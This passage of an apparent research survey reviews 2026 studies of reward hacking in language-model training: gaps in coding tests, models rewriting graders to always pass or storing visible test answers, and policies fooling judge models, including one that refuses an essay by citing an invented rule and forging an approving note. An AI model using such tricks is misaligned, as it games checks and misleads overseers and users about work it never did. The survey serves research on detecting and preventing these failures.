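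Scores can also rise and then fall without a corrupted verifier. Plesner and colleagues' Llama 3.1 model reached 0.658 when trained on the original test results, then fell to 0.505 by the end. Hou used exact rewards and saw accuracy peak and then drop by ten points when the learning rate was too high. A useful comparison therefore needs a clean run with the same settings, as well as separate measurements of the proxy and gold scores.

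Apart from the database experiments, most of these models had fewer than ten billion parameters. A stronger policy might find tricks that these models never tried, but it might also solve the task before a weak trick becomes common. The injected triggers are simpler than most real faults, which can depend on both the problem and the response. The roughly 60 phrases used to study conditional advantage all appeared in 5–15% of the model's initial responses, so those runs don't test exploits that a policy almost never produces at first.

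## Coding experiments with incomplete tests and alterable graders

Researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier in the arithmetic experiments, but verifiers for coding tasks already have errors. An incorrect program can pass for two reasons. The tests may omit the cases it gets wrong, or the model may have changed the grader or written code that treats the tests as a special case, so that passing no longer depends on solving the problem.

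### Bugs and hacks

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, illustrate the difference with exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. In one exercise, each attack on a game character poisons it for a fixed number of seconds, and a function must return the total time under poison. If two attacks overlap, the shared seconds count only once. The model could see three tests. Suppose a program ignores overlaps and simply multiplies the number of attacks by the duration:

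| Attack times (seconds) | Duration | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2 (not among the tests) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The program passes because no test contains overlapping attacks. On the input in the last row, the poison lasts through seconds 1, 2 and 3, but the program counts second 2 twice. A Qwen3 model made a subtler mistake with overlaps and passed the same three tests. Khalifa and colleagues classify that mistake as an ordinary bug. They reserve "reward hacking" for responses that exploit the tests, for example by storing the answers to the visible tests or rewriting the test file to accept anything.

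A fourth test with overlapping attacks would catch the bug, and hidden tests would catch the stored answers. Extra tests don't help if the model can overwrite them. Ignoring overlaps earns a reward on this exercise and perhaps a few like it, while overwriting the tests earns one on every exercise, whatever the program does, so the two failures should also behave differently in training.

### Training on incomplete tests

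In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang tested whether ordinary gaps in a test suite harm training. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems. The reward for one version came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the reward for the other came from about 105 automatically generated extra tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds, and neither version had a KL penalty. After 400 steps of GRPO, Zhang used extra tests to score both versions on 292 held-out problems.

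The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on the unseen problems (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap below 1.5 points as acceptable. That margin is generous, because training improved either version by only about two points on average. The top of the interval is about a third of that improvement, so the study rules out a large loss, but the original tests may still have noticeably reduced what the model learned.

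Accepted errors did not spread either. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. These shares include some correct programs that the extra tests wrongly rejected. To check whether 400 steps was too short, Zhang ran 800-step experiments on two other small models, one from DeepSeek and one from Meta's Llama family. The share of groups in which only accepted errors passed did not grow in either experiment. The DeepSeek result is convincing, but the Llama experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points over the run.

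Zhang could predict where the errors would occur by taking 16 samples per problem from the untrained model. On problems where some of those samples passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. The mistakes also predated training. For 9 of 11 recurring mistakes, the untrained models' accepted errors produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.

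GRPO does not directly favour accepted errors over correct programs in the same group. But in 11.9% of the groups where anything passed, every passing program was an accepted error, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. Accepted errors still didn't become more common, probably because a mistake about overlapping attacks doesn't help on the next problem, so training has no general habit to reinforce. Even within the largest recurring error, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

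### A steady gap instead of a curve

With incomplete tests, the gap between proxy and gold scores was present from the first steps and stayed roughly constant while the gold score rose. These results don't resemble the rise and fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. The best-of-n formula for a pass-or-fail verifier, in which the hacked share is fixed, describes them better.

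Stopping training early can protect the gold score when the proxy is a reward model, but it would not have helped in Zhang's experiment, where the gold score did not decline. The problem there was that the training reward overstated the model's ability, and evaluating the model on a separate set of problems with better tests was enough to reveal this.

There is weak evidence that training on the original tests hurt performance on problems where those tests had gaps. On unseen problems of this kind, the Qwen model trained on the original tests finished 1.6 points behind the other version. But five problems accounted for 60% of that difference, and for the DeepSeek model, the version trained on the original tests finished ahead.

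The reassuring average may not hold for larger programs, which have more features for the tests to miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' pass rates on visible tests of individual features and on hidden tests that combine those features. Zhang cites its estimate that the gap widens by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* measured agents that had already been trained, so its result doesn't show whether training widens the gap.

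### When the model can edit the grader

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code, an environment with an exact gold score and a check that the model can edit. It uses the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one short file with the problem and another with the check, and returns its own versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned check passes, while the gold score is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem.

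For example, given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, the answer 3 × 7 + 5 earns both the proxy reward and the gold reward. A model that can't find this answer could change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, which earns the proxy reward but a gold reward of 0.

Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO to train eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was available to them throughout training.

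The researchers then prepared those six models with distillation, a common method in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. They collected 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable check, as a developer without access to the gold score would have to. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. o4-mini had produced them without being asked, sometimes altering the check when it failed to find a solution.

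All six models still had hacking rates near zero when reinforcement learning began. Within 100 steps, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had started to exploit the check, and their hacking rates peaked at 80–90% of responses. The 7-billion-parameter model hacked 96.3% of the problems in its final evaluation. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, almost never hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The gold score fell in the two heavily affected models as hacking increased, but levelled off in the two that had hacked without distillation.

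The handful of contaminated examples caused the change, at least in the 7-billion-parameter model. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero. *Right in the Right Way*, a 2026 paper on training with human demonstrations, provides some independent support. It reused the environment with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations, and ordinary RLVR again quickly learned to exploit the check.

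The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 eventually hacked about 80% of the time at all three proportions. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks. The original data contained more, but after training on it the same model had hacked less than 20% of the time.

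Distillation also affected which hack the models learned. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model disabled the check, as o4-mini had. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that found the loophole through reinforcement learning alone left the check intact and changed the problem to one it could solve.

The hacking carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a judge model flagged 4% of a Qwen coding model's passing programs as hacks before any of this training and 41% afterwards. The flagged programs stored the answers to visible tests, a trick the model had not learned from Countdown-Code. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the percentages are approximate, but the increase is large.

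### Failure, retreat and return

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave models similar access on harder problems. They trained Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on medium and hard LeetCode exercises. A response earned 0.5 if its program compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, although the researchers never prompted them to.

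Many responses tried this from the first step. Most attempts failed because the new tests still checked something, and the models' programs couldn't pass them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models tried to solve the problems without hacking, with little success. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that couldn't fail, and hacking dominated the rest of the 200-step run. Both models followed this sequence with all five random seeds.

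By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems and Llama hacked 78.9%. When Wu and Tang removed write access for the evaluation, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for a version that had never had access. The gap was smaller on HumanEval, where Phi-4-mini scored 57.3% and the version without access scored 68.2%. Much of the loss was therefore specific to the kind of exercise on which hacking had earned reward, though general programming ability also declined.

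### A sudden onset

With reward models, the gold score bends gradually. An exploit that works on every problem can remain rare for a long time and then take over quickly. The equation of motion from Rad and colleagues shows why. Suppose the exploit always passes and nothing else does, and let b be the probability that the policy uses it. Then J is −1, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(b(1 − b)), and the equation becomes

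$$\frac{db}{dt} = \eta\,\left[b(1-b)\right]^{3/2}$$

In units of 1/η, the exploit takes 43 to go from 0.1% to 1%, 14 to go from 1% to 10%, and 11 to go from 10% to 90%, so it spends 84% of that time below 10%. This model has no true threshold, but a run of fixed length can end before a rarer exploit becomes common, which would look like a threshold.

Once every response in a group passes through an altered check, the group provides no training signal, so training no longer pushes the model back towards solving the problem. This may explain why hacking persisted once established, even though the gold score was near its minimum.

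The rebound that Wu and Tang observed is harder to forecast than the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the early part of a run helped to predict the later part. Between steps 10 and 25 of Wu and Tang's experiment, hacking was declining and honest attempts were increasing, so anyone extrapolating from those steps would have predicted a healthy run. The rebound began when the model came upon a rewrite that worked, and nobody could have predicted from the earlier scores when that would happen. The two patterns might still look similar on a graph if the gold score rose during the retreat and fell during the rebound. Like the experiments with corrupted verifiers, the coding studies don't test the reward-model formula directly.

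### What decides whether a model finds the exploit

Wu and Tang's models that trained without write access and received it only in the final evaluation hacked 2.5% and 1.9% of the problems. Write access alone was therefore not enough to make hacking common, and the models also needed to be rewarded for hacking during training.

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model produces it, as with the trigger words in the arithmetic experiments. Wu and Tang sampled 256 responses per step, so an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses would turn up about once every 390 steps, nearly twice the length of their runs. Distillation on contaminated data can raise how often a model produces an exploit before reinforcement learning begins, which is one explanation for the change in Khalifa and colleagues' models.

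How often the model earns reward honestly also affects how strongly GRPO reinforces a hack, because GRPO compares each response with its group. Suppose one of 16 responses successfully hacks the grader. Its advantage is about +3.87 if the other 15 fail, but only about +0.88 if eight of them are correct. GRPO therefore reinforces the same hack more than four times as strongly on a problem that the model can't otherwise solve.

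Wu and Tang tested this explanation in two ways. When they replaced the medium and hard exercises with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama still solved fewer exercises and returned to hacking. They also limited the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Lower limits shortened the retreat and made successful hacks occur earlier in both models.

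Scarcity of honest reward could also explain why the two studies disagree. Without distillation, Llama 3.2 and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did not learn to hack Countdown-Code. In Wu and Tang's environment, the same three models reached hacking rates of 75–79%. Hard LeetCode problems probably offered less honest reward than Countdown, but Wu and Tang also used a much higher learning rate and a different prompt. The comparison does show that a model that resists hacking in one environment may hack in another.

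Even in a single environment, the initial hacking rate does not reliably predict the onset of hacking, which *SimHack* (2026) defines as the first training step at which at least half the sampled responses hack. In its coding experiments, hacking developed very differently from the same starting model under different training settings, and a higher initial rate did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset.

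### Penalizing shortcuts inside the model

Wu and Tang's remedy uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In each pair, one sentence expressed an intention to game some measure and the other an intention to do the real work. The average difference in activations between the two defines a direction, and a response's shortcut score is its position along that direction. The score separated hacks from other responses at 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

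During training, they reduced the reward of any response whose shortcut score was above its group's average. If z is the number of standard deviations above the average and α is the strength of the penalty, the more successful of their two versions changes the reward r to

$$r' = r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right)$$

The hacking rate depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, α. Without the penalty, a successful hack with z = 1 would earn a reward of 3.5. With α = 1 it still earns about 0.94, more than the 0.5 for a program that compiles but fails the tests. With α = 2 it earns −1.62, less than the failing program. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

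At the higher strength, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the LeetCode problems, recovering most of the drop from the 15.2% solved by the model without access. The method also cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in one Qwen3 model and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the other. However, α = 2 removes all the reward from a correct program whose shortcut score is even slightly above average, which may explain part of the remaining drop in problems solved. Wu and Tang tested only one kind of exploit, and they acknowledge that stopping the model from editing the tests would be simpler.

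### Training on whole repositories

Developers who train agents on whole software projects can prevent an agent's changes to test files or its working environment from affecting the reward. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a system that applies the agent's finished patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the developers' own tests there.

This protects the grader, but the agent may still be able to find the published fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually build a training task by copying a project and rolling the copy back to before the fix. If they do this carelessly, the copy still contains the later history, including the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a Xiaomi model, names leaked solutions as a recurring failure in this kind of training.

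A copied fix is correct, so the proxy and gold scores don't differ if the gold score measures whether the patch is correct. They differ only if it measures whether the agent can fix bugs that have no published solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that cleaning the environment in advance can't remove every such shortcut, because agents find new ways to gather information as they improve.

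When a reward gives partial credit for the share of tests passed, agents can also exploit it by passing new tests while breaking features that already worked. To prevent this, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives zero reward to any patch that breaks an existing test.

Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, found no training studies of verification in agentic coding. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) now provides one, mainly about tests that reject correct patches. Of the tasks it judged in SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training, 55% had at least one test that rejected correct patches. On two other benchmarks, models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than models trained on the original tasks.

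Selecting the original tasks by pass rate, a common precaution that requires fewer resources, gave no such gain. Under GRPO, a task that no attempt passes provides no training signal, so removing it changes little. Faulty tasks that some attempts pass remain after selection and continue to influence training. The study's gains are larger than the 0.20-point difference between Zhang's two versions, but they come from correcting the opposite error in a different setting. The study does not resolve how to remove tasks whose tests accept wrong patches, so the benefit of removing them in repository-level training is still unknown.

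## Experiments with judge models as the reward

Judge models learn to score text, as reward models do, so the four claims from reward-model training should fit them better than they fit other verifiers. Those claims are that the gold score rises and then falls, that the curve follows a formula in the KL divergence, that larger proxies help while larger policies do no extra harm, and that a KL penalty works like stopping training early. Several experiments from 2026 test some of these claims. Most of the experiments use tasks that no program can check, such as fiction or medical advice, so the gold score usually comes from a stronger judge or a panel of judges.

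### Rising and falling gold scores

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with judges in place of reward models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores without writing any reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and no KL penalty.

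Most of the policies eventually earned the full 9 points from the judge that trained them, but their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found the same divergence in short-story writing. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked the better one, and an online version of DPO updated the policy. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, and the researchers converted its comparisons into Elo ratings. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the training judge's rating kept rising. That drop means the gold judge would prefer the final policy to the step-320 version in only about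 15% of comparisons.

Training against a judge does not always raise the gold score, even temporarily. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The judge saw each problem and solution but no reference answer, and the reward was its calibrated confidence that the final answer was correct. The gold score was accuracy against the reference answers. In 12 pairings of policy and judge, mean accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than four percentage points, roughly the margin of error. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. In the worst case, it rose from 62% to nearly 100% as accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

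When Wang rewarded true correctness instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no detectable progress even with this reward.

Most of the errors the judge accepted were ordinary mistakes. One solution correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it.

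Accuracy on the responses sampled during training rose and then fell in 11 of the 12 pairings, resembling the familiar curve. Wang checked four of the pairings at step 50 and found that the policy's random samples had mostly become more like its single most likely answer, which was correct about as often as before. The rise in a gold curve can therefore depend on how a study samples responses.

### Judges that reason before they answer

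Raychev and colleagues compared judges that give only a verdict with judges that write out their reasoning first. They trained the answer-only judges to imitate the gold judge's verdicts, and trained the reasoning judges with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the gold judge's verdict, whatever their reasoning. On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

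As rewards, they usually did worse. The answer-only judge gave the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons:

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead at peak (gold Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
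| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, or about two wins in every three comparisons. Policies trained with answer-only judges also lost less between their peak and the end of the run, an average of 60 points compared with 130. More training did not always make a reasoning judge a better reward. A judge that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

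This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each combination had only one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs. Raychev and colleagues also asked a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the peak outputs in two of the settings. The gold ratings imply that answer-only training should win about 69% of comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% with the 14-billion-parameter ones. It won 17 of 40 (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%). In the first setting the lead disappeared, which is a larger drop than would be expected just from using a second judge with different preferences. High ratings also went with formulaic writing. In that setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's peak outputs began with the same line.

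Liu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they used reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores kept rising until the end of training.

Differences in how the judges were trained explain much of the conflict. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then used GRPO. When they skipped the imitation and used GRPO alone, as Raychev and colleagues had, the policies' gold scores fell again. At 4 billion parameters, the two kinds of reasoning judge agreed almost equally with the gold judge, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, yet they led to opposite outcomes. The length of the reasoning also mattered. Judges that had imitated about 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict led to worse hacking than those that had imitated 200, and on average neither matched the judge that had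 imitated nearly 1,000.

The gold judges also differed: Raychev and colleagues' gave only verdicts, and the answer-only proxies did best, while Liu and colleagues' reasoned, and the proxies that copied its reasoning did best. A policy may get the highest gold score when it is trained against the proxy that most closely copies how the gold judge works, which would fit both results. Neither study tested this, although Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that their gold and answer-only judges share preferences inherited from the original models. The studies also used different tasks, algorithms and run lengths, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning itself makes a judge safer to optimize against.

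### Fooling the gold judge

Gold scores rose in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but not because the responses got better. The researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy in all of them. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then marked a false end to its response and added a note, as if from someone else, approving of the refusal. Gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then quickly, probably because the policies had discovered strategies like this one.

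The prompt for the judges already contained rules against such tricks, because Liu and colleagues had seen similar outputs in preliminary runs. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to describe this particular pattern, but the judge still gave the refusals high scores.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. The policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% of those on the harder general prompts. The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It invented extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to penalize the other response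 for missing them.

Gao and colleagues had warned that if a proxy and a gold model shared blind spots, their scores would show an improvement where none existed. Here the gap between proxy and gold scores would not have revealed the problem, since both scores were high and the user still had no essay. The proxy may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was vulnerable too. The problem was easier to detect in policies trained with answer-only judges, because the gold judge gave them lower scores.

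### Judge size, policy size and the gap between them

The benefit of a larger proxy carries over well to judge models. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, Raychev and colleagues' answer-only judges produced peak gold ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719 at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one. Across all their runs, each doubling of judge size was associated with about 136 more points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. This resembles the logarithmic trend for reward models, although the fit uses six coefficients to describe 16 runs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) likewise reports that a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained against the weaker Flash Lite, started hacking sooner when the judge was weakened further.

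The benefit might come from the judge's own ability or from its lead over the policy. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a strong model with a weaker judge. Wang designed the GSM8K experiments to separate the two explanations. For each pairing, Wang chose a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then calculated

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

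where F₀ is the share of wrong answers accepted before training and F the share accepted later. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, so h was about 0.37.

One pair of runs most directly tests whether a wide gap in ability between policy and judge protects the judge from hacking. The gap was wider for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge than for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Yet hacking reached h = 0.5 after about 26 steps in the first run, compared with 90 in the second. Hacking also came sooner with the wider gap in another pair that Wang had chosen in advance.

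Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones ended with lower values of h, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was only −0.30, but 12 pairings are too few to show that the two correlations differ. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so Wang's experiment provides little evidence about supervision by a clearly weaker judge.

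Judge size also predicts the final h poorly across model families. Within each family, the larger judge ended with a lower h, but judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2.

Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Wang notes that they described this as contrary to other results inside their organization. Wang's results on policy size are mixed. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached h = 0.5 sooner but h = 0.3 at about the same time. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached h = 0.3 slightly later.

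Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges provide the best evidence that larger policies exploit a judge sooner. Gold ratings peaked near step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, near step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of training for the two smaller ones. The largest policy still had the highest peak. However, Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, and a larger policy may simply reach a higher divergence in the same number of steps.

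### The formula and the KL penalty

None of these studies tests the formula. Raychev and colleagues fitted curves to the KL divergence but left them out of their evidence because they could no longer fully reconstruct how their saved values had been processed. Some values were negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence. Wang's runs do show that hacking doesn't reach a given level at the same KL divergence for every judge. When the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges were compared, hacking reached h = 0.3 at 5 to 7 nats in one pairing and at 14 to 16 nats in the other. Reward models differ in the same way, so this result is compatible with a formula whose coefficients depend on the judge.

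The claim that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping is also untested. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to training with answer-only judges and found that hacking still occurred. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the weakest penalty gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. The strongly penalized policies had moved much less from their starting point, so they may have stopped short of the peak. Testing the claim would require comparing the gold scores of penalized and unpenalized runs at the same distance from the start.

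### When the judge misapplies a rubric

Many developers give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. It can be wrong because the judge misapplied a criterion or because the rubric omitted something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

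They first compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on responses from an untrained policy. The figures below are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Undeserved credit, medicine | Credit withheld, medicine | Undeserved credit, science | Credit withheld, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
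| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All five judges wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly withheld it. Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria for which all three frontier models rejected the credit. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

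The weak judge's initial 10% rate of undeserved credit in medicine was thus a poor predictor of the effect of training. By the end, most of the additional credit the policy had gained was undeserved, because training had concentrated on cases where the judge was lenient. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced nearly the same rise in medicine, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size and extends it to larger policies.

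On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

The judge wrongly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion (36% of mistakes), left the required point unstated (35%), or only discussed roughly the right topic (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training.

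Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when training has stopped helping without consulting stronger judges. They put the rubric C in the policy's instructions, sample responses o to prompt x, and calculate how probable the policy would have found those responses without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}\right]$$

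The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if given it. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the frontier panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. The weak judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, so it did not indicate that training should stop earlier.

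### When the rubric leaves things out

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the frontier panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics. Without them, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's scores rose by about one point for completeness but fell by 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

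A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while under 9% depended on the response avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly. Responses became much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they did not train with a rebalanced rubric.

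Their HealthBench result therefore calls for some caution, because HealthBench also puts most of its weight on the presence of content. The self-internalization gap also can't reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong thing, because it compares the policy with its own behaviour under that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without rubrics still preferred the original model.

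### Biases planted in a judge

Unmodified judge models have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced one bias at a time. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: particular words, expressions of blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. They used the score without the bonus as the gold score and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for each feature on instruction-following and on medical questions.

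Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, and the gold score levelled off or fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the rewarded feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It generally began earlier when, in the first 60 steps, responses with the feature had been about as likely as others to succeed at the task. Self-praise, which was associated with failure at the task, took longest to emerge in both domains.

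Self-praise also did the most damage once it emerged. On an instruction-following benchmark, the original model scored 31.7, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1, respectively. This is consistent with the arithmetic experiments, in which the collapses came from trigger phrases that accompanied wrong answers. Biases that take a long time to appear may therefore be more harmful, and a short pilot run would miss them.

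### Agreement as a guide to choosing a judge

Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with a trusted reference on a fixed set of responses. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on medical, legal and financial tasks with rubrics. They screened 52 judges, trained Qwen3 policies against a dozen of them, and had three frontier models score the results.

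Measuring how closely judges agreed with frontier models helped to identify very weak judges, but it did not predict which of the others would produce better policies. On HealthBench, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.46 when trained against Grok 4.20 and 0.37 when trained against GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the frontier models. On the benchmark's hard questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had agreement scores of about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but training against Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training against Qwen3 8B produced policies that scored below the untrained model.

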